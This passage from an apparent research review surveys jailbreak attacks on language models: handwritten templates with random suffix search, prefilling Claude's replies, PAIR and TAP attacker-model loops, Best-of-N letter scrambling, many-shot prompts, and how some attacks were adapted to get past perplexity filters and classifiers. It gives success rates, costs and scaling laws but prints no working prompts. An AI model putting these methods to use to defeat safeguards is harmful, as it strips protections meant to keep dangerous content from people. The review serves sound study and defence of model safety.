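On the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request, so the search added nothing. That release had blocked most of the public jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. The template was also handwritten, but it was new, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned it against that model. OpenAI's safeguard evidently did not cover handwritten jailbreaks in general.

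The template alone never worked on the Llama models, so every success there depended on the search. For Llama 2 7B, half of the final success rate also depended on starting from a suffix that had already worked elsewhere. Such a start shortened the search, and most requests then needed fewer than 200 changes. Even 4,000 changes on Llama 3 8B took only about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. Jain and colleagues put the budget for a GCG search at 513,000 model evaluations, though that search was for a suffix meant to work on many requests and two models.

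The attack's success on GPT-4o depended heavily on the template. The standard template succeeded 0% of the time, and adding random search barely helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues then rewrote the template by hand, guided by the model's output probabilities on a single example request. The new template succeeded 72% of the time before any search. A tester who used only the standard template could have reported that GPT-4o resisted the attack.

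R2D2's developers trained the model specifically to resist GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 6% on it. Random search with the standard template reached 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular layout, a request followed by a suffix. They switched to a template containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, which succeeded 90% of the time alone and 100% with random search.

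A low score under GCG can understate how vulnerable a model is. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a direct GCG attack succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 77% of requests to Mistral, a gap the paper attributes to Llama 3's strong safety training. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached 100% on the same Llama model using random changes. Llama 3 may well be harder to attack than Mistral, but 5% is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack also used a template, so the comparison does not show that random changes work better than gradients.

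With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate was 100% on all ten models whose replies Andriushchenko and colleagues had three other judges mark. Llama 3 70B also gave 100% for every model, a phrase-matching rule gave at least 90%, and Llama Guard 2 gave at least 86%. The high rates therefore do not depend on one lenient judge, although a rate of 100% on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 94%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also caution that a reply scored 10 out of 10 would not always help an attacker.

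### A different route for Claude

Anthropic did not give developers the token probabilities, so random search could not run on Claude. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried reusing a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4, unchanged. They also tried prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's developer interface that let developers write the first words of Claude's reply. Prefilling lets an attacker directly supply the agreeable opening that a suffix search is meant to produce.

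The table gives GPT-4's verdicts with the main part of the template in the system prompt.

| Claude version | Template alone, one try | With GPT-4 suffix, one try | With GPT-4 suffix, up to 100 tries | With prefilling, one try | With prefilling, up to 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% | 82% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 100% (with false positives) |
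| 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Different methods produced the 100% success rates in the last column. The template alone was enough on Claude 2.0, and adding the suffix made the attack less successful on Claude Instant 1.2. On Claude 3 Haiku and 3 Sonnet, the suffix raised the first-try success rate from almost zero to about 70%, a clear case of transfer between developers' models. The suffix had no effect on Claude 3 Opus, where only prefilling worked.

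Claude 2.1 was the most resistant version, and the 100% attack success rate against it is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Some of the replies that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10 opened agreeably but then only repeated the template's empty placeholders. The phrase-matching judge also counted replies like these as successes, so its lower figure of 86% does not establish the true rate either.

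Some of the success attributed to prefilling came from the template used with it. Without the template, a prefilled opening succeeded on 36% of first tries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34% with Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the template raised these rates to 100% and 98%. The template made less difference on Claude 3 Opus, where it raised the rate from 64% to 76%.

A template with no optimised suffix succeeded on 92% of requests to Claude 2.0, so the 2.1% that Zou and colleagues had measured mainly reflected suffixes that did not suit the model. Claude 2.0 still had some resistance, since Chao and colleagues had reached only 4% with an attack in which another language model revises the prompt after each refusal. The template's success also depended on access to the system prompt. When Andriushchenko and colleagues put the whole template in the user's message, which is all that an ordinary chat user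 controls, the success rate on a single try fell from 92% to 6%.

### Closing the interface features

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from Claude 4.6 and later versions, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. OpenAI had earlier changed a setting that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that this change made two older attacks ineffective, because they had used the setting to work out the model's probabilities. During their own experiments, OpenAI still returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough for random search. These values varied slightly between identical queries, so the feedback to the search was sometimes misleading, but it still reached a 96% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo.

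Removing prefilling would have blocked the only method that worked on Claude 3 Opus in these tests. It would have protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less, because the template and the GPT-4 suffix, sent in the user's message alone, succeeded on 78% of first tries. A developer cannot withdraw such features from an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can write the start of its reply and read all its probabilities.

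### Filters for unreadable text

Suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they rarely look like language. A perplexity filter uses this to detect them. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, its logarithm is

−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and random strings have high perplexity. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's plain requests, so that none of those would trigger it. One version scored the whole prompt, and another scored it in short windows so that a long readable passage could not hide a few strange tokens. Across five models, the whole-prompt version let through at most 1% of GCG prompts and the windowed version let through none.

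The filters also blocked legitimate prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%, rising to 16% when Guanaco computed the perplexity. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites another early study that found many false alarms when a filter relied on perplexity alone. Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them.

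An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and readable. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. Even a small weight on perplexity got most prompts past the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed filter. With a larger weight, the jailbreak stopped working. A shorter suffix did better, with a 52% success rate before filtering and about a third of prompts passing the windowed filter. They concluded that the search methods of the time could not achieve both aims well.

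*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported a less reassuring result on a deliberately simple task, stopping a model from ever writing the word "purple". The filter separated ordinary suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but after the researchers adapted the search to the filter, the suffixes had lower perplexity than the natural prompts. This does not directly contradict Jain and colleagues, because getting a model to write one harmless word is probably easier than getting it to answer a dangerous request. It does show that an optimised string can have low perplexity.

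Perplexity filters miss attacks made of ordinary sentences. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a windowed filter cut the success of GCG and random search to almost nothing, but an attack that replaced words while keeping the prompt readable still worked. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 fluent prompts at five thresholds. The perplexity check flagged none of them, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed through. The paper attributes this to using the filter against the wrong kind of attack, since the filter's designers had already said it would miss prompts written by people.

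## Attacker models, repeated attempts and long prompts

Perplexity filters miss attacks written in ordinary sentences, and by late 2023 researchers were using language models to write such attacks. These attacks need only the target's replies, so they can run directly against GPT-4 or Claude, whereas GCG depends on prompts transferring from other models. Other attacks from 2024 don't require careful writing and instead rely on thousands of attempts or a very long prompt.

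### PAIR: one model revises prompts for another

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It works as a loop:

1. An attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt meant to achieve it.
2. The target answers that prompt without seeing any earlier attempt.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is, the search stops.
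4. If not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and produces a new prompt.

PAIR normally runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. The attacker's instructions suggest one of three approaches: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Role-play worked best, producing 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

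PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna when the attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model, and on 69% when the attacker was GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a less effective attacker.

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten of the most popular public jailbreak prompts, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. On a January 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, the public prompts succeeded on 3% of requests on average and PAIR on 48%. PAIR had up to 90 tries and each public prompt had one, but the extra tries cannot explain the whole gap, because the ten public prompts together would have reached only about 30% even if each had succeeded on different requests. On the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 51%. There the extra tries could explain the whole gap, since ten prompts at 20%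 each could in principle cover every request.

PAIR's success rates may be too low because its judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the replies that human annotators had labelled as jailbreaks in a sample of 100. It wrongly flagged 7% of the others. Chao and colleagues chose it because they considered false alarms worse than missed jailbreaks.

It is less clear how much PAIR gains from feedback. In tests on Vicuna, most successes came in the first or second round, and the attacker model writes its first prompt before seeing any reply from the target. Longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and beyond 50 rounds the attacker model tended to repeat itself. PAIR's success on an easy target such as Vicuna therefore comes partly from making 30 separate attempts.

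### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards variations that have strayed from the original request before they are sent to the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and TAP keeps the ten best prompts for the next round. It runs for up to ten rounds, which limits the total to 400 queries. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes TAP as a beam search, meaning a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

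Mehrotra and colleagues tested both methods on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows their results alongside the original PAIR results. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Target | PAIR, Chao and colleagues | PAIR, Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88%, 10 | 94%, 15 | 98%, 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4%, 56 | 0%, 60 | 4%, 66 |
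| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51%, 33 | 56%, 38 | 76%, 23 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 60%, 40 | 90%, 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48%, 24 | 44%, 47 | 84%, 23 |
| GPT-4o | – | 78%, 40 | 94%, 16 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3%, 14 | – | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 0%, – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24%, 55 | 60%, 116 |
| PaLM 2 | – | 86%, 28 | 98%, 16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73%, 24 | 81%, 11 | 96%, 12 |

The query counts in the first column are not comparable with the others because Chao and colleagues averaged over successful requests only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures. Counting failures would raise PAIR's average on GPT-4 Turbo from 24 to 58 if every failure used all 90 queries. The two teams also tested different releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo.

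Both methods did badly on Llama 2, and PAIR did badly on the early Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive safety training. But random search later reached 100% on the same Llama 2 model, and a handwritten template alone reached 70% on Claude Instant 1.2. PAIR's scores of 4% and 3% therefore mostly reflect the limits of its attacker model. On an older set of 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR scored 10% on Llama 2 and 6% on each of the two Claude models.

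TAP outperforms PAIR because it branches and filters out off-topic prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues removed each feature in turn in tests on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without the filter, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 23 to 55. Off-topic prompts can score well enough to displace useful ones, and an attacker model with one in its history is more likely to write another.

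The size of TAP's advantage over PAIR is less certain. The GPT-4 judge counted 13% of failures as successes. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's lead was 18% when people judged the replies and 40 percentage points when GPT-4 did. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR, so some of its lead there may come from the extra queries.

TAP's prompts transferred unevenly to other models. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 42 of the 50 requests. Of the 42 successful prompts, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 10 on PaLM 2, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. TAP succeeded on 98% of requests when run directly against PaLM 2.

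Both attacks are inexpensive. PAIR took about half a minute and cost about three cents per request on Vicuna, while GCG took almost two hours. TAP cost less than $3 per request on the closed models. Ordinary wording also helps attacks get past filters. In Chao and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The filter worked better on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate fell from 51% to 17%. PAIR's prompts came from attacks on the undefended models, so these figures don't show how well it could do if it ran against the filter.

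### How far repetition alone can go

Both methods make many attempts at each request, and more attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Against a model that refuses 98% of attempts (p = 2%), an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding on a given request within 50 tries and a 98% chance within 200.

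That conclusion assumes that every request has the same chance. If request i has its own chance pᵢ, the expected success rate over n requests is the average

R(k) = (1/n) × [(1 − (1 − p₁)^k) + … + (1 − (1 − pₙ)^k)].

Requests with pᵢ = 0 add nothing to the success rate, however large k is. If half of all requests have pᵢ = 0, the success rate cannot exceed 50%. The table compares two models that have the same success rate when each request is tried once.

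| Tries per request | Every request has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever requests differ in difficulty. For a given average chance per try, the success rate after many tries is lower than if all requests were equally hard, because repeated successes on an easy request count only once. An attacker's tries may also not be independent. Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that PAIR's parallel conversations often opened with nearly identical strategies, in which case 30 attempts are less effective than 30 independent ones.

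### Best-of-N: thousands of altered copies

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 tries on each. The method takes a plain harmful request, randomly scrambles, capitalises and alters some of its letters while keeping it readable, and sends the result. It repeats this with fresh alterations until the judge counts a reply as a successful jailbreak or the tries run out.

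| Target | 50 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. They estimated that 100 tries cost about $9 for GPT-4o and $14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similar attacks on GPT-4o had a success rate of 56% when the request appeared in an image and 71% when it was spoken aloud.

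Altering the request contributes more to an attack's success than repeating it. Over 500 tries on each of three models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same plain request. When a successful variant was sent again, it worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on GPT-4o, so success depends partly on finding a wording the model is vulnerable to and partly on chance in how the model samples its response.

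These results rule out a single chance of success, p, for every try. If p were constant, the 34% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 50 tries would imply a p of about 0.8% and a success rate of 98% after 500 tries. The observed rate was 57%. Requests evidently differ a great deal in difficulty, and their order of difficulty is similar across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8.

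Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a power law to the success rate after N tries:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.47 at 1,000, a factor of 0.53. Multiplying by 0.53 again gives 0.25, or a success rate of 78%, which matches the measured rate at 10,000 tries. When Hughes and colleagues forecast the results for text at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 alone, they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

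### Do some requests never break?

Under the power law, aN^(−b) shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the success rate approaches 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually break any request, but note the need for tests at much larger N. Their suggestion is partly a result of the formula they chose. After 10,000 tries, 35 of the 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80 of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro remained unbroken. The data do not show whether the chance of breaking these requests is tiny or zero, because 10,000 straight failures are compatible with a chance of up to about 0.03% per try.

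Forecasts of the success rate depend on whether requests that have resisted every attempt so far are assumed to be breakable. Hughes and colleagues tried giving these requests a small chance of success instead of none. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the forecast error for text from 3.3 to 0.9 points, but for images the forecast overestimated the final rate by 32 points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) later found that Best-of-N success does not follow a clean power law. It points out that averaging many unequal chances can produce something close to one, even though each request follows the simple formula. It attributes the speed-up in success that another group reported at very large N to the limited number of requests in the test sets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the ceiling. When Best-of-N was combined with other techniques, a large share of requests never broke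 in 100 tries, while others broke on nearly every try. A smooth spread of chances could not describe this pattern, even after the researchers added a group of requests with no chance of breaking. Success rates were still rising at 100 tries, so some of the unbroken requests would probably have broken later. For now, forecasts well beyond the number of tries made are mostly guesses about the hardest requests.

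Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one false success in 200 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests many times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal. The rate fell to 50% when a language model judged the replies with a more careful scoring method, and to 42% when the researchers read them informally. Hughes and colleagues avoided most of these errors by checking every flagged reply by hand, although they counted partial information as a success. However, their correction made the measured success rate too low, because a search that had stopped at a false success did not resume. They attribute the apparent levelling-off on Claude 3 Opus to this.

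### Many-shot jailbreaking: hundreds of examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning, and with enough examples the target model continues the pattern by answering the real question. The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

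On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On an easier test, in which models answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Mistral 7B. Llama 2 70B followed the same trend, but its short context window limited the number of examples.

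Anil and colleagues also fitted a power law, to a different quantity:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = Cn^(−α) + K.

In this formula, n is the number of examples in one prompt, not the number of tries, and P is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful reply. C sets the starting level, and α sets the speed of learning. If K is zero, α is 0.5 and the reply starts with a 2% chance, using four times as many examples would halve the logarithm of P and raise the chance to 14%. Four times as many again would raise it to 38%. If K is above zero, the probability levels off below certainty, much as unbreakable requests limit Best-of-N. The measured curves became straight lines on logarithmic axes, so they show little sign of such a limit at the lengths tested.

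The examples in the prompt need not cover the topic of the final question, so an attacker doesn't need sample answers on that topic. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned from the examples faster, which made them easier to attack this way.

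Ordinary safety training lowered the chance of a harmful reply for a given number of examples in the prompt, but did not slow the model's learning from them, so an attacker needed a longer prompt. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the paper, reports that this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found instead that success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens, regardless of the number of examples. That is almost twice the longest prompt that Anil and colleagues describe, so both accounts could be right at different lengths. Adding a few examples may even make an attack less likely to succeed. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues,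 2023), which uses PAIR and TAP to compare model versions, found that models refused more often when a short prompt included a jailbroken answer.

Long prompts and repeated attempts are more effective when combined. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fixed prompt with 100 examples succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Adding it to Best-of-N raised the success rate after 6,000 tries from 74% to 89%, and the combination reached 74% after 218 tries. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that, for a fixed computing budget, fewer tries with long, harmless padding always beat more tries with short prompts.

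### Which of these attacks are adaptive?

PAIR and TAP are adaptive attacks, and a many-shot prompt is a fixed one. Best-of-N could count as either, because it uses the replies only to decide when to stop.

None of the standard forms of the four attacks counts as adaptive under Nasr and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a redesign aimed at the particular defence. In one experiment by Hughes and colleagues, standard Best-of-N succeeded on 5% of requests to Cygnet, a model that the security company Gray Swan had protected with several defences. Hughes and colleagues then adapted the attack by changing the model's standing instructions so that its replies would be harder for a filter to recognise, and success rose to 67%. In most of the successful cases, Cygnet cut its answer short, but only after giving some harmful information.

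### The same methods on models from 2025 and 2026

TAP provides the clearest comparison with recent models. Mehrotra and colleagues used it to reach a 60% success rate on Claude 3 Opus, while in 2026 Franco reported 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Franco used different requests and a different judging rule, so the exact improvement is unclear, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to judging alone.

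Evidence for other developers' 2025 models comes from a different kind of attack. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) used fixed scripts of five messages that build up to a harmful request, automating what human attackers do over several turns. On 1,000 scripts about illegal activities, GPT-5 complied with 44%, compared with 59% for the older GPT-4o and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the final message was sent alone, it succeeded 29% of the time with GPT-5 and 27% with GPT-4o, so GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o was in resisting the build-up. Because the scripts never changed in response to a refusal, Gemini's 0.2% is weak evidence of how it would fare against TAP or 10,000 tries of Best-of-N.

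## The same attacks run on older and newer models

Success rates from separate studies are a poor guide to progress, because each team chose its own questions, judge and number of tries. Running the same attacks on several models under one set of rules gives a better comparison. Chu and colleagues did this for eight models in 2024. *JailbreakRadar*, the 2025 edition of their study, added DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and kept the original scores for the other eight.

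### Seventeen attacks on nine models

Chu and colleagues ran each of the 17 methods separately on each model, so the adaptive methods started a new search for each one. Methods that use a helper model to revise prompts were limited to 50 revisions per question. Five methods needed access to a model's internals, so they ran only on open-weight models.

The table shows the percentage of the 160 questions that got a compliant answer. The DeepSeek-V3 column comes from the 2025 edition, and the other columns are the same in both editions.

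| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | PaLM 2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain question) | 44 | 38 | 31 | 39 | 39 | 47 | 49 |
| AIM, a public prompt | 99 | 62 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Random search (LAA) | 100 | 74 | 88 | 88 | 55 | 85 | 100 |
| PAIR | 62 | 80 | 48 | 46 | 41 | 78 | 92 |
| TAP | 81 | 71 | 44 | 47 | 43 | 74 | 76 |

The remaining two models were Vicuna, which answered 52% of plain questions, and ChatGLM3, which answered 38%.

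The Llama columns give the cleanest comparison over time, because Meta released the three models in that order between July 2023 and July 2024 and all three are about the same size. AIM's success rate fell from 13% to zero, and two other popular public prompts fell from 14% and 20% on Llama 2 to zero on Llama 3.1. Over the same three releases, PAIR fell from 48% to 41% and TAP stayed between 43% and 47%. Random search had the same success rate on Llama 2 and Llama 3, then fell to 55% on Llama 3.1.

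The two GPT columns are less useful for measuring change. The label "gpt-4" referred to the June 2023 release throughout the study. The GPT-3.5 label also referred to a June 2023 release until February 2024, when an update made public prompts much less effective. AIM's 99% was therefore probably measured before the update, in which case the two columns compare a weaker and a stronger model from the same month.

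DeepSeek-V3 was the newest model in the study and the easiest to jailbreak, with an average success rate of 75% across the attacks run on it. The AIM prompt, public since 2023, still worked on every question. Public prompts became less effective only on models whose developers had taken steps to block them.

Some fixed attacks worked better on more capable models. Encoding the question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, succeeded on 14% of questions to GPT-3.5 and 49% to GPT-4. When the prompt also included instructions on how to begin and style the answer, the rates were 31% and 74%. According to Chu and colleagues, weaker models often cannot decode the question, while stronger ones can but have had too little safety training on text in that form.

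### Results on questions the model would refuse

On Llama 3.1, PAIR's average of 41% is barely above the 39% for plain questions, but the results differ widely between kinds of question. In eight of the 16 categories in *JailbreakRadar*, including malware, terrorism, hate and illegal activities, the model answered at most 10% of plain questions. In the other eight, including politics, impersonation and adult content, it answered at least 40%. Averaging the published scores within each group gives these percentages.

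| Attack on Llama 3.1 | Eight categories it mostly refused | Eight other categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain question) | 4 | 74 |
| AIM | 0 | 0 |
| Random search (LAA) | 24 | 86 |
| PAIR | 26 | 57 |
| TAP | 24 | 62 |
| GCG | 31 | 65 |
| AutoDAN | 33 | 68 |

PAIR raised the success rate from 4% to 26% on the questions that the model normally refused. On the milder questions it lowered the rate from 74% to 57%, perhaps because the rewritten prompts looked suspicious or drifted from the question. As a result, the overall rate changed little.

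Random search looks much weaker on this breakdown. More than half of its successes in the first group came from one category, questions about getting round safety filters, where it succeeded every time. It got no answers on malware, disinformation or terrorism. Chu and colleagues suggest that particular English phrases trigger extra safeguards in Llama 3.1, and random search leaves those phrases in the question. Translating the questions into Zulu removes them, and this succeeded on 40% of the terrorism questions. Each category has only ten questions, so the category scores are rough.

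AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them, using the model's internals to measure which changes help. AIM and the other two public prompts never worked on Llama 3.1, but AutoDAN reached a 33% success rate on the questions the model usually refused. So handwritten jailbreaks can still be a useful starting point after they stop working on their own.

The differences between models are also clearer on serious questions. The nine models answered an average of 3% of plain questions about illegal activities. On this topic, the average success rate across all attacks was 62% on GPT-3.5, 43% on GPT-4 and 58% on DeepSeek-V3. The rate for Meta's models fell slightly with each release, from 22% on Llama 2 to 19% on Llama 3 and 16% on Llama 3.1.

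### The same method with and without a new search

Chu and colleagues' transfer test, which reused prompts found on Vicuna, also included PAIR. Comparing those results with the results of running PAIR directly on the target model isolates the effect of searching on the target, because both tests use the same method, questions and judge.

| Target | Plain question | PAIR prompts reused from Vicuna | PAIR run on the target |
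|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 38 | 40 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 61 | 92 |
| Llama 2 | 31 | 24 | 48 |
| Llama 3 | 39 | 27 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39 | 28 | 41 |

On GPT-4, the reused prompts succeeded about as often as plain questions, while a new search doubled that rate. The new search also succeeded more often than the reused prompts on every other model, though by only 13 percentage points on Llama 3.1.

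TAP's prompts transferred better. On GPT-4, reused prompts succeeded on 63% of questions, compared with 71% when TAP ran on GPT-4 itself. A saved set of TAP prompts would have given a fairly good estimate of TAP's success rate on GPT-4, but confirming this requires running both tests.

Filters also reduced some attacks' success rates far more than others'. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta for detecting jailbreak text, cut random search's average success rate across the nine models from 87% to zero, and AIM's from 62% to zero. PAIR's rate fell only from 64% to 56%, and TAP's from 65% to 59%. With eight defences combined, random search still scored zero, while PAIR reached 16% and TAP 19%. A classifier can learn to recognise the template that random search puts in every prompt, whereas PAIR's and TAP's prompts vary. But an attacker who knew about Prompt-Guard could rewrite the template,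 so the zero for random search is probably too low.

### GPT-3.5 before and after an update

Chu and colleagues repeated the attacks every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024 on the models that OpenAI offered under the names "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4". On 16 February, OpenAI switched "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 release to one from January 2024, skipping the stricter November 2023 release that had blocked most of Shen and colleagues' prompts.

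Every attack except PAIR became less effective on GPT-3.5 after the switch. The public prompts and most of the encoding and translation attacks largely stopped working. The success rates of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz stayed fairly stable. GPTFuzz randomly mutates handwritten jailbreaks and keeps the successful versions. Chu and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the exact size of each change is hard to determine.

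GPT-4 serves as a control because its label pointed to the same release for the whole period. Its results changed little, apart from small declines for one public prompt and for Base64. If a change in the judge or the attacks had caused the drop in GPT-3.5's results, GPT-4's should have dropped too, so OpenAI's update is the likely cause.

The retests support the view that OpenAI's update blocked known prompts better than it blocked methods that write new ones. The evidence is stronger if PAIR and TAP generated new prompts for each fortnightly retest, as they had for the main test. If Chu and colleagues instead reused saved prompts, the stable results would mean that even old PAIR prompts still worked after the update.

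### Ten releases of GPT

Liu and colleagues tested ten dated releases of GPT on the same 160 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They reported the share of attempts each release rejected, so the success rates below are 100% minus their figures.

| Release | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 28.7 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
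| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.5 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46.3 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 8.8 | 66.2 | 45.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 15.0 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 30.6 | 86.3 | 36.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 46.3 | 78.1 | 89.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 31.9 | 54.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 28.1 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 |

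Progress across these releases was uneven. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the share of plain questions that GPT-3.5 answered fell from 29% to 2.5%, but PAIR's success rate against it barely changed, rising from 75% to 77%. The November release resisted all three attacks better than the January release did. GPT-4 Turbo improved until January 2024, but GPTFuzz's success rate then rose from 46% to 86% on the April release.

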